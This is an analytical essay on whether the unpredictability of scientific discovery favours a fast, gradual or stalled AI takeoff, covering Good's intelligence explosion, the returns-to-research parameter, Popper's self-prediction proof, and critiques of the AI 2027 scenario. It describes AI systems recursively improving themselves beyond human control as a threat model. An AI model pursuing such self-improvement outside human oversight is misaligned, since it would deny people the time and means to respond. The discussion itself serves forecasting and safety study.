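# Does the unpredictability of knowledge growth favor a fast AI takeoff, a slow one, or neither?

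## Takeoff speed and three meanings of unpredictability

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed describes how long that period lasts. Forecasts range from minutes to centuries, and some people expect no real takeoff. The speed affects how much time governments, companies and the public would have to notice and respond. It also depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet, and people have drawn opposite conclusions about takeoff from that fact.

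The idea of a fast takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (often dated 1965), Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) reproduces. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

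Good's argument gives a reason to expect each machine to design a better one, but no reason to expect the improvements to stay large or come quickly. If each generation improved on its predecessor by half as much as the previous generation had, intelligence would rise forever but never pass a fixed ceiling. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) took the open problem to be whether an AI that reinvests its improvements in further improvement can keep getting good returns. The term "intelligence explosion" now usually means AI progress that accelerates because AI systems are improving AI systems, however long the process takes.

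### Fast, gradual or stalled

A takeoff is fast if it lasts less than about a year and gradual if it lasts about one to ten years. If progress slows so much that the same advance takes more than ten years, the outcome is a stall.

Yudkowsky sketched three scenarios that roughly match. In his "explosion", an AI improves itself by rewriting its own software or getting hold of more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. In his "combustion", AI takes over the world's intellectual work a little at a time. Economic growth rises without a jump, and people have some chance to react. In his "fizzle", engineers build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it does less interesting work than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made. Nobody bothers to run millions of copies, because they would achieve only slightly more than one.

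Writers use "slow takeoff" for both gradual takeoffs and stalls, which causes much confusion. Kokotajlo sets out definitions of both kinds for the research group AI Impacts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, which is a stall. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year. That would seem fast to people living through it, and it fits a gradual takeoff far better than a stall.

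Both senses can appear in a single essay. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra first describes people who worry little about AI as expecting a very slow takeoff. She then says these people expect no takeoff at all, and uses "slow" for the view that the world will become unrecognisable within years of AI automating science.

"Slow" can also describe a takeoff's smoothness rather than its duration. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon (2024) complains that people use the word for a takeoff without sudden jumps. Such a takeoff may well finish sooner, he argues, because developers would use AI for AI research throughout, whereas in a jumpy takeoff they would start only near the end. Definitions also differ on when takeoff begins. Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures it from the point when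 AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to the point when it could automate 100 percent, so most of the interval passes before AI matches people at everything. A good reason to doubt a takeoff of months may therefore not be a reason to doubt a transformation within five years.

### The feedback loop and its brake

While people do most of the research, better AI increases the number of researchers only to a limited extent. Once AI systems do the research themselves, they improve their own software, and the improved software does more research on the same computers.

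Diminishing returns slow this loop, because each further improvement takes more research than the last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The first fish caught live in the shallows and bite at anything. The remaining fish are warier and live deeper, so the wait between catches grows from minutes to days. One of his real examples is drug research, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

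Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy model to weigh the feedback loop in AI research against diminishing returns. A fixed stock of computer chips at first runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers, and four after the next doubling. How soon that next doubling comes depends on how many papers it takes.

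| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Cost triples each time | Cost doubles each time | Cost rises by half each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

When each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. When each takes only half again as much work, the doublings come faster and faster, and their number becomes infinite at eight months. The model stops describing anything real some time before that. Improvements get harder to find in every column, so diminishing returns alone don't determine whether progress will slow. That depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

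The returns to research, or *r*, summarize that contest in a single number. *r* is how many times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, which is the total research done on the problem so far. In the table's three columns, *r* settles at about 0.6, exactly 1, and about 1.7.

If efficiency grows as cumulative research to the power *r*, then doubling efficiency means multiplying cumulative research by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But the previous doubling also doubled the number of AI researchers, so the time needed changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2. The dividing point is 1 because this factor is less than one when *r* is above 1, which makes each doubling faster than the last, and greater than one when *r* is below 1, which makes each slower. Forethought gives two examples in which the first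 doubling takes a month. If *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If *r* is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up, but not how fast it is at the start. Takeoff can therefore be gradual with *r* above 1, and software can still improve a lot quickly with *r* below 1. In Forethought's case with *r* at 0.7, progress slows from the first month on, yet the software becomes about thirty times better in a bit under a year. With *r* at 1.1 and a first doubling that takes six months, progress accelerates throughout, but a thousandfold improvement still takes nearly four years. If the first doubling takes one month, the same improvement takes less than eight months.

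The starting pace could also jump. Forethought put the doubling time of AI software efficiency at around six months in 2025. It guessed that this might drop to a month or two once AI had fully automated the research, because the computers used to train a leading system can then run a huge number of copies of it.

*r* can also change over time. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, use human population growth to show a loop with *r* above 1. More people grew more food and also found better ways to grow it. Starting from about 200 million people in the year 0, successive doublings took roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Thorstad uses the same history as a warning. A well-known model from 1960 extended the accelerating curve and predicted an infinite population by 2026, whereas the United Nations projected in 2019 that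 the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Davidson and colleagues also hold that any accelerating process eventually meets a limit, after which *r* drops below 1 and the curve bends into an S, so the two accounts do not really conflict. The dispute is over how far AI could progress before that happens.

Hardware can create feedback loops too, since AI could design better chips and, with robots, build more of them. Davidson and colleagues add up the *r* of each loop to get the total *r*, so each added loop makes acceleration more likely. Loops that run through factories take longer, though. This is the reasoning behind the gradual takeoff Cotra describes, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate only after machines have also taken over the physical work. For software alone, published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1.

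### What exactly nobody can foresee

The unpredictability premise is the claim that future knowledge cannot be foreseen. People use it to mean at least three different things, some much stronger than others.

The weakest meaning concerns content. Nobody can say which ideas people or machines will find next. Someone halfway through a crossword cannot tell you what she will write at 14 across, because if she could, she would already have solved that clue. Karl Popper developed a similar idea into a logical argument that no one can predict their own future knowledge.

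A stronger version says that nobody can forecast the pace of discovery, meaning how fast measured performance or efficiency improves, whatever ideas bring the improvement about. A builder who opens up the walls of an old house is often in this position. He may find nothing behind each wall, or he may find rot that leads to more rot, so he cannot say whether the job will take six weeks or six months.

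Even if we can't predict the content of new knowledge, we may be able to predict the rate at which it grows. Our crossword solver may know that she finishes most puzzles in twenty minutes. Similarly, nobody can say which uranium atom in a reactor will split next, but before the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi calculated that the chain reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks, and it behaved as he expected. Yudkowsky, who tells this story, cautions that nobody understands thinking machines as well as Fermi understood neutrons, so a forecast that precise is out of reach. He does hope to answer the coarser question of whether self-improving AI would set off an explosive chain of further improvements at all.

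The strongest version is that nobody can even put odds on the pace of discovery. When you draw from a shuffled deck of ordinary cards, you cannot say which card will come next, but you know that each of the 52 is equally likely. In an unfamiliar game with a deck you have never seen, you could not give meaningful odds that the next card wins. You could say "fifty-fifty", but you would have no basis for that number, because you would not know what cards there are or what counts as winning.

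This last step matters for takeoff because a person can be unsure of the rate and still have a view about it. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop alone would sustain accelerating progress at about 50 percent, leaving aside any human efforts to slow it down. Someone who believes only that the pace is hard to forecast can accept such a figure, and may consider it a fair way to express their uncertainty. Someone who believes that no probability can be justified has to reject it, along with 5 percent and 95 percent.

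People have drawn four conclusions about takeoff from versions of the premise that knowledge growth is unpredictable. Some say it counts against a fast takeoff, because forecasting an intelligence explosion means forecasting discoveries that nobody can foresee. Others say it counts against a slow takeoff, because a confident forecast of steeply diminishing returns is just as much a claim about ideas nobody has had. A third group says it counts against the outcomes in between, because if *r* could lie almost anywhere, it is probably not close enough to 1 to give years of steady progress. On this view, the likely outcomes are a very fast takeoff or a stall. A fourth group says it does not count against any particular outcome, so forecasts of takeoff speed have to rest on other evidence.

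## The logical argument that no system can predict its own future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) gave the best-known argument that nobody can foresee future knowledge. He aimed it at what he called historicism, the view that history follows laws scholars can use to work out what must happen next. One of his main examples was Karl Marx, who expected societies to move from feudalism to capitalism to socialism in a fixed order. Popper had developed most of his case by 1935, but he thought it showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he claimed to have refuted historicism on strictly logical grounds, as the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts.

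### Popper's five steps

Popper's preface gives the argument in outline:

1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of human history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicists were trying to build such a science, so historicism fails.

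*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus's prediction that population growth would soon cause mass starvation. The prediction failed because people later learned how to grow more food, manage land better and limit births. Malthus took the farming he knew as given, so his forecast depended on nobody finding anything much better, even if he never mentioned future discoveries.

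The first step includes a very general prediction about future knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought it extremely likely that knowledge would keep shaping history as it had in the past. So he can't have meant that nothing about future knowledge is foreseeable.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is that if knowledge grows, nobody can know today what people will first learn tomorrow. Popper found this step convincing in itself. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who took the argument from Popper, illustrated it in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, two people are talking in the Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. To explain, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so he invents the wheel himself.

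He could have avoided the trap by predicting what the invention would do without saying how it would work. For example, he could have said that within ten years one person would be able to move a load that now takes four. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* notes that at the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to make a set. Forecasts of AI takeoff are similar, since they concern what AI systems will be able to do and when, without specifying their designs.

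The main objection in Mises Wire is that Popper gets his conclusion from a definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people don't yet know, then nobody knows any of it now. Similarly, a professor might tell his students that they will miss some exam questions because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to, but this doesn't show that the exam contains such a question. Likewise, Popper's definition can't show how much future knowledge there will be. The writer would happily bet that there will be plenty, but bases this on the historical evidence that the past was full of discoveries nobody anticipated.

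The story of the wheel leaves out part of what Popper meant by "knowledge". Baczyński (1999), in *Refutacja determinizmu naukowego w ujęciu Karla R. Poppera*, points out that Popper was thinking of scientists coming to accept theories they now don't accept or have never heard of, so the ideas themselves need not be new. A researcher may therefore be able to write down every idea she plans to test and still not know which ones will work.

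### The proof behind the second step

Popper admitted that his short argument for the second step was not a proof. He had tried to give one in a 1950 paper, *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*, and he developed it further in *The Open Universe*, which he wrote in the 1950s and published in 1982. Baczyński reconstructs the reasoning from both works.

The argument starts from an intelligence imagined by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the whole future from them. Popper replaced this intelligence with a predictor, either a person or a machine, that is part of the physical world and subject to its laws. The predictor measures things with limited accuracy and derives its forecasts from those measurements and known laws.

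Popper then defined "scientific determinism" as the claim that such a predictor could forecast the state of any closed physical system, from inside the system, to any desired accuracy. He also required that the predictor be able to work out beforehand how accurate its measurements need to be. Without this condition, a determinist could blame every failed forecast on poor measurements.

A predictor that forecasts itself needs a description of its own state, but producing the description changes that state. Popper compared this to someone drawing a plan of the room he is in. The plan can include the furniture and even the sheet of paper, but it never includes the line he is drawing, because adding that line takes a new stroke that is also missing from the plan.

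Computing time also limits self-prediction. Suppose a machine will take ten hours to complete a calculation, and someone asks it at the start what the result will be. If it answers by working through the calculation step by step, it needs at least ten hours, so the forecast arrives no earlier than the result. Popper likewise argues in his preface that self-prediction in general succeeds only once it is too late to count as prediction.

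A predictor that cannot forecast its own results also cannot forecast what it will do because of them, or how those actions will affect its surroundings. Some events are therefore unpredictable from within the world, and scientific determinism is false. Popper extended this argument to societies. People and machines that exchange results form one large predictor with the same limitation, so no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

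The ten-hour example leaves a gap, because the machine might find a shortcut. A child can tell that the sum of a million even numbers is even without adding them up. But a standard argument from computer science shows that no shortcut works for every calculation. Suppose a forecasting program could inspect any other program and determine within an hour whether it will print 0 or 1. A programmer could then write a program that runs the forecaster on a copy of its own code, waits for the answer and prints the other digit. The forecast for that program would be wrong, so no forecaster can work for every program.

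The contradiction also requires the forecast to arrive before the contrary program must print its digit. If the forecaster needs three hours and the program must print within two, the program cannot use the forecast and no contradiction arises. The forecast may still be correct, but it arrives at least an hour after the digit.

Popper's argument in his 1950 paper was more complicated. As Izolda Takács notes, he derived the impossibility of self-prediction from the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that a sufficiently strong, consistent mathematical system cannot prove its own consistency. Popper considered a machine that has to predict whether it will later be able to answer a question of this sort about its own stored information. But an engineer could build the machine to answer all such questions with an error message, which would be easy to predict. Contrary programs avoid this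 problem. In the 1960s, Michael Scriven and Donald MacKay made similar arguments in debates about free will, using people who defy predictions about themselves instead of programs.

The logical proof doesn't require any randomness in nature, since the contrary program and the computer it runs on are both deterministic. McDonough explains Popper's belief in the second step differently. He says Popper thought the world was more like a cloud than a clock, and too disorderly to forecast far ahead. Popper did hold that view, but it makes unpredictability a matter of degree. McDonough himself thinks economists may be able to forecast the effect of a stimulus over a few years, though not over ten, whereas the logical proof has no such time limit.

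### Forecasts that the proof allows

The forecaster is wrong about the contrary program because somebody wrote that program to make the forecast fail. The same forecaster might be right about every spreadsheet and chess program. Popper's proof is limited in the same way. It shows that every predictor will fail somewhere, but not that it will fail often. It rules out a predictor that could forecast everything to any desired accuracy, but a useful forecast of AI progress doesn't require such a predictor.

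The proof also depends on the predictor being part of what it predicts. An observer with a computer ten times as fast could run the contrary program, including its built-in forecaster, and learn the digit after about six minutes. The difficulty returns only if the observer gives the answer to a program that can contradict it. Takács argues that an all-knowing predictor is impossible even as an abstract ideal, which seems too strong if the predictor does not reveal its answers.

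Nobody can observe human knowledge as a whole from outside in this way. Anyone who worked out next year's discoveries in detail would already know them this year. Published forecasts can also change what happens. McDonough observes that capitalists could read Marx, learn what was supposed to destroy capitalism, and reform it in time. A forecast that AI research is about to become much harder could lead investors to spend less on it, which would help make the forecast true, or lead researchers to look for another approach, which might make it false. How much this matters depends on the subject, since an astronomer's calculations don't noticeably affect Jupiter's orbit.

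If a forecaster gives the contrary program a 50 percent chance of printing 0, neither digit contradicts the forecast. In his London Review of Books review of *The Open Universe*, the biologist John Maynard Smith accepts Popper's conclusion in the form that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty, which leaves room for probabilistic predictions. Popper had no general objection to assigning probabilities to events he thought nobody could predict. In the theory of probability that Maynard Smith describes, a coin's propensity of one half to land heads is a property of the coin, like its mass, even though no one can forecast a particular toss.

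Popper's short argument doesn't apply to predictions of the rate of discovery, and his proof applies only weakly. The short argument works because describing a new idea in full means already having it, but an estimate that mathematicians will prove about as many theorems next year as this year contains none of those theorems. The proof applies because the number of discoveries a laboratory makes is one of its results, and a laboratory that read a forecast of twenty discoveries could deliberately stop at nineteen. So no laboratory can have a method that is guaranteed to predict its own output, though it can still make estimates that are usually about right.

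Popper says in the preface that his argument does not rule out every kind of social prediction, and both McDonough and *Can we predict the future course of history?* quote the passage. Economists, for instance, can test a theory by predicting that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. He meant to rule out predictions of historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. The blog post infers that Popper's argument leaves room for the work of Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of how societies change and tests them against historical data.

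AI takeoff depends heavily on new knowledge, so it falls within the part of history that Popper thought unpredictable. Forecasters can still make conditional predictions, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that Popper separated these, which have the form "if X happens, then Y will happen", from unconditional prophecies that Y will happen. For example, if AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and *r* stays above 1, software progress will accelerate. This follows from the arithmetic of the feedback loop, so no future discovery can overturn it. The claim that *r* will stay above 1 is an unconditional prophecy.

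Popper accepted some unconditional forecasts, such as those of eclipses, because the solar system is isolated and keeps repeating the same motions. He thought societies were neither isolated nor repetitive. He also distinguished laws from trends, which may stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change. A forecaster who relies on a trend therefore needs to explain why it exists and whether those conditions will last. Estimates of *r* are trends in Popper's sense because they come from past data on research and performance. His warning about extrapolating from trends is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on his proof.

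### From the content of discoveries to their rate

Popper's argument bears on takeoff speed only if, when nobody can foresee which ideas will come, nobody can foresee how fast progress will be either. The crossword example showed that this doesn't always follow. A hypothetical laboratory helps show when it does.

The laboratory tries to make AI software more efficient. It tests 200 ideas a year, and for several years about one in ten has worked. The staff cannot name the next ten improvements because, although they may have all 200 ideas on a list, they don't know which ones will work. They can still estimate that they will find about twenty improvements next year, with the tenth coming around midyear. If each idea has a one-in-ten chance of working, independently of the others, the total will fall between 12 and 28 about 95 percent of the time.

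This estimate holds only if conditions stay much the same. If the easy improvements run out and only one idea in twenty works, the laboratory will find about ten that work. If AI systems allow it to test 20,000 ideas a year, its records become a poor guide, because nobody knows whether the additional 19,800 ideas will be as good as the ones the staff used to pick by hand. Forecasters would face the same problem in a takeoff.

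Forecasters often deal with such problems by assuming normal conditions. Graham Macdonald's *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995) discusses how the philosopher G. A. Cohen did this for a Marxist theory that societies tend to develop their productive powers. Cohen held that the theory would not be wrong if a meteor destroyed all human society, because it described only what happens in normal conditions. The laboratory can likewise exclude fires and bankruptcies from its estimate, but not surprising ideas, because those are what it is trying to count.

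The laboratory could predict the number of improvements exactly and still be badly wrong about the year's progress, because most of that progress may come from a single idea that nobody foresaw. Suppose that nineteen of the twenty improvements each make the software 1 percent more efficient, and the other one doubles its efficiency. Together they make it about 2.4 times as efficient, while twenty 1 percent improvements would make it only about 1.2 times as efficient.

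The unpredictability of future ideas therefore matters more for the rate of progress when progress comes from a few large ideas than when it comes from many small, separate improvements. The surprises in many small improvements largely average out, but with a few large ideas the rate can be almost as unpredictable as the ideas themselves. A large idea may also change how researchers look for later ones, which would affect the rate for years. Popper's proof does not show which pattern AI research follows.

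### Rescher on the volume of science

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher built a general theory on the difference between content and volume. In *Scientific Progress* (1978) and later books, he held that we cannot tell from present science what future science will contain, but that effort brings diminishing returns, with the number of first-rate findings growing as the logarithm of the total effort spent on science. Each further first-rate finding then requires multiplying the total effort by the same factor, so science can keep up a steady pace of major discoveries only if its resources grow exponentially.

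Rescher also explained why this should happen. Scientists begin with phenomena within easy reach, then need more and more powerful equipment to study higher energies, lower temperatures or smaller scales. On this account, someone can know that the next stage of physics will cost more than the last without knowing what physicists will find.

Rescher's position is consistent, because predicting the number of findings does not reveal what they are. Recent first-rate findings are hard to count, though, because scientists often recognise a finding's importance only after later work has built on it. His law is also a claim about how discovery works, and researchers could find a better way to make discoveries. Popper might have called the law a trend with an explanation, which is more reliable than a bare trend as long as the explanation applies. But Rescher's explanation is about probing nature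 with instruments, and it isn't obvious that people who improve software run into the same obstacle.

Even if Rescher's law holds exactly for AI research, it doesn't determine whether progress will accelerate. If cumulative research must grow tenfold for each new first-rate finding, acceleration still depends on how much each finding improves AI software.

| Gain in software efficiency from each finding | Returns to research (*r*) | Progress once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips |
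|---|---|---|
| 3 times | about 0.5 | slows down |
| 10 times | 1 | keeps a steady pace |
| 100 times | 2 | speeds up |

The findings become harder to make at the same rate in every row. The rows differ in how much each finding improves performance, which Rescher's law doesn't cover. So a forecaster who can predict how many discoveries will be made still needs to know their effect on performance before drawing a conclusion about takeoff.

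### Deutsch on probabilities

The physicist David Deutsch is much more sceptical than Rescher. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he uses "prediction" for conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, and "prophecy" for claims about what nobody can know yet. Forecasts that depend on future knowledge are prophecies in this sense, and Deutsch thinks stating them as probabilities does not help.

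Deutsch contrasts the future of civilization with a game of Russian roulette. A player knows the possible outcomes and can calculate their chances from the number of bullets and chambers. The future of civilization depends on ideas that nobody has had, so we don't know all the possible outcomes, let alone how probable each one is. He says that people in 1900 didn't consider nuclear power or the internet unlikely, because they had never thought of them.

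The strongest version of the unpredictability premise is Deutsch's objection that a forecaster's list of possibilities is incomplete. Popper's proof doesn't support this objection, because it rules out only predictions that are guaranteed to be right. The objection works well against someone in 1900 who tried to assign a probability to every energy source people might use in 2000, since their list would have left out nuclear power.

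The objection has less force against forecasts of takeoff speed, because forecasters can easily list every possible outcome without knowing what people and machines will discover. Takeoff will be fast, gradual or stalled, or it will never happen. Forecasters may still have no basis for giving one outcome more weight than another.

Deutsch could answer that a probability without a good explanation behind it is only a guess. Someone who agrees with Rescher could reply that regularities in past research, and an explanation of why they hold, give the probability a basis. Popper's proof cannot settle this dispute, which is about how well the past record of discovery applies to research by machines.

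### What follows for takeoff speed

Popper meant his proof to cover calculating machines as well as people, so it would apply to an AI system far more capable than any human researcher. Such a system might predict human discoveries quite well, much as a fast computer can run a slower computer's program and get the result first. But it would have no guaranteed way to predict all of its own discoveries. Making the system more capable would not remove this limit, because the discoveries it had to predict would also come from the more capable system.

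The proof limits how far in advance someone can know a result, but not how soon the result arrives. It therefore doesn't rule out self-improvement, even fast self-improvement. An AI system can find a better algorithm without having foreseen it, as human researchers often do. A chess program may be unable to predict its next move before it finishes calculating, but the calculation may take only a thousandth of a second.

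The proof rules out any method that is certain to forecast takeoff correctly every time, but it still allows probabilities, such as the 50 percent that Davidson and colleagues gave for the software loop. It gives no reason to raise or lower that figure. A fast takeoff, a gradual one and a stall all depend on what researchers and machines have yet to find, and the proof gives no reason to think large discoveries are more or less likely than small ones.

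## Unpredictability as an argument against fast takeoff, and the reply that it cuts both ways

Some of Popper's admirers nevertheless cite his proof as a reason not to expect a fast takeoff. They have recently criticized AI 2027, a fast-takeoff scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI systems become better programmers than any human in 2027 and far surpass people at nearly everything within about a year.

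### The case against AI 2027

Brett Hall, who presents a podcast about Deutsch's ideas, argues in ToKCast's *AI and Philosophy of Science* (2025) that the scenario wrongly assumes AI will create knowledge by Bayesian reasoning, which means adjusting the probabilities of theories as evidence comes in. He says Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who fear advanced AI, make the same mistake, as do the "accelerationists" at the other extreme. His objection is about how new explanations arise, so it doesn't by itself favor any particular takeoff speed.

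Deutsch therefore thinks that anyone who says people will solve a problem within a given number of years is prophesying, as he told the podcaster Joseph Walker in *Against Bayesianism*. He accepted that this criticism would apply to his own book if its remarks about ending death from ageing had set a date. He thinks even knowing about one discovery in advance wouldn't help much. Someone in 1900 who learned by magic that nuclear power was coming might have predicted that carbon dioxide would never build up in the atmosphere, because they couldn't have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power.

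Vaden Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, uses Popper's proof to argue against forecasts of a technological singularity. He accuses forecasters of ignoring Popper's distinction between laws and trends. Unlike laws, he writes, "trends stop". If a child grows one foot in her first year and two in her second, for example, it would be silly to predict that she will be fifty feet tall at fifty.

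As an argument against fast takeoff, this comes to four steps:

1. A fast takeoff would depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet.
2. Nobody can predict such discoveries or say how probable they are.
3. So nobody has good grounds for forecasting a fast takeoff.
4. So we should not expect a fast takeoff.

If Deutsch is right about probabilities, the third step follows from the first two. But the fourth doesn't follow from the third. Having no reason to think that a jar holds an even number of marbles doesn't show that the number is odd.

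Some critics of AI 2027 go further and predict that AI will keep improving as a tool and automate narrow tasks, without causing lasting unemployment or a singularity, and that people today would recognise the resulting future. But this is also a forecast about discoveries nobody has made, so by the second step of the argument they have no grounds for it, and the premise lets them conclude only that nobody knows what will happen.

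The critics are confident because they also hold that language models can only recombine what is in their training data, and that nobody will build a machine that creates new explanations until philosophers understand how people do it. If they are right, current methods will not start a takeoff, whether or not discovery is predictable. But this gives no reason to expect a long wait, since by their own principles nobody can foresee when the philosophical breakthrough will come. Their claim about philosophy is also a prediction of what a future invention will require, and they say nobody can know that kind of thing in advance.

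### The mirror argument

If the four steps were a good argument against an intelligence explosion, the same steps would make an equally good argument against diminishing returns.

| Step | Against an explosion | Against diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An explosion depends on future improvements staying easy enough to find. | Diminishing returns that prevent an explosion depend on future improvements becoming hard enough to find. |
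| 2 | Nobody can predict those improvements or give odds on them. | Nobody can predict those improvements or give odds on them. |
| 3 | So nobody has good grounds for forecasting an explosion. | So nobody has good grounds for forecasting such diminishing returns. |
| 4 | So we should not expect an explosion. | So we should not expect such diminishing returns. |

The reasoning is the same in both columns, but the conclusions are opposite. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and doesn't otherwise. The fourth step must be wrong, because it leads us to expect neither outcome when one of them has to happen. Without that step, the conclusion in both columns is that nobody knows which outcome to expect. The same substitution works for a forecast of a gradual takeoff or a stall.

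History also has examples of people who forecast too little discovery. Zender, whose notes follow Deutsch closely, cites the physicist Albert Michelson, who announced in 1894 that physicists had already found all the more important fundamental laws. Relativity and quantum mechanics arrived within a few years. Masrani's own examples of people mistaking trends for laws include *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*, two books that warned of scarcity. But unforeseen ideas can also hold a technology back, as one did in Deutsch's story about nuclear power.

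Deutsch rejects the usual case for diminishing returns. When Walker raised the possibility that scientists have picked all the low-hanging fruit, Deutsch called this "the epitome of the wrong theory". In his view there is more low-hanging fruit in physics than ever, but academic culture stigmatises picking it. He may well be wrong, and there is a good deal of evidence that ideas get harder to find. But a sceptic of fast takeoff who relies on Deutsch's premise about unpredictability can't also cite him as a reason to expect ideas to run out.

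The reply that unpredictability cuts both ways doesn't show that an intelligence explosion and a slowdown are equally likely, because it gives no probability for either.

### Forecasting events without foreseeing discoveries

Opponents of the sceptical argument often say that prediction must be possible because superforecasters have unusually good records at predicting things like elections and wars. Deutsch's supporters answer that no superforecaster has ever predicted the content of a new scientific discovery.

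Both sides can be right, just as people could predict television without knowing how to make a set. AI 2027 relies heavily on forecasts of this kind. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of the scenario's authors, covers the growth of time horizons and effective compute. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for software improvements.

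Forecasting either one doesn't require foreseeing any particular discovery, so AI 2027 is compatible with the claim that the answer about superforecasters defends. The scenario's numbers could still be unreliable, since a person who predicts elections well may be poor at predicting research.

Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a similar objection to Masrani's use of Popper. He granted that the arrival of dangerous AI may be harder to predict than the climate in 2100, but he thought the difference was one of degree because forecasters can extrapolate in both cases. For AI, they can estimate what computing power equal to a brain's would cost in a given year if chips kept improving at their historical rate. Masrani replied that the two differ in kind, because climate forecasts rest on physical laws and AI forecasts only on trends.

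Masrani is right that physics makes climate models more trustworthy. But the climate in 2100 also depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, which depends on technologies nobody has invented yet. Climate scientists therefore make their forecasts conditional on a path of emissions, and AI forecasters can do the same with spending on chips. A trend in AI progress may also end because progress speeds up. We know that a child will stop growing because we have seen many children grow up, but we have no such experience with machine civilisations.

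In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of a post that used Deutsch's ideas to argue against AI 2027, Yarrow liked the argument but called the ideas "creative conjecture rather than settled truth". The post's author agreed, on the grounds that all knowledge is conjectural. Yarrow meant something stronger, because he or she had looked for academic philosophers who had seriously examined Deutsch's book and found few.

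Deutsch told Walker that even legitimate predictions are conjectures, which people may act on when they come from a good explanation and the rival explanations have failed under criticism. The forecast of an intelligence explosion can be a conjecture too, and it comes with an explanation, the feedback loop in AI research. A follower of Deutsch who rejects the forecast therefore has to criticise that explanation, perhaps by arguing that improvements will get harder faster than the workforce grows, which is an argument about *r* rather than about unpredictability.

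### Slow change as the default

One way to break the symmetry is to argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever predicts a fast takeoff, because things usually change slowly. On this view, if we can't predict how knowledge will grow, we should expect slow change by default.

Thorstad makes the most careful argument of this kind, against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He treats the claim that growth will keep accelerating for a long time as an extraordinary one that needs extraordinary evidence, and concludes that the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis are "undersupported".

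He doesn't rely on the burden of proof alone. Besides the fished-out pond, the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper lists three further reasons for doubt:

- **Bottlenecks.** The narrow neck of a bottle limits how fast liquid can leave it, however wide the rest is. In the same way, one component that nobody can improve quickly may hold back a whole AI system.
- **Physical and financial constraints.** Cramming more transistors into the same space keeps getting harder and more expensive.
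- **Sublinear growth.** In a 2022 study by Thompson and colleagues, exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in performance.

The strength of the last reason depends on the scale of measurement. In chess, each extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a player whose rating rises linearly becomes exponentially harder to beat.

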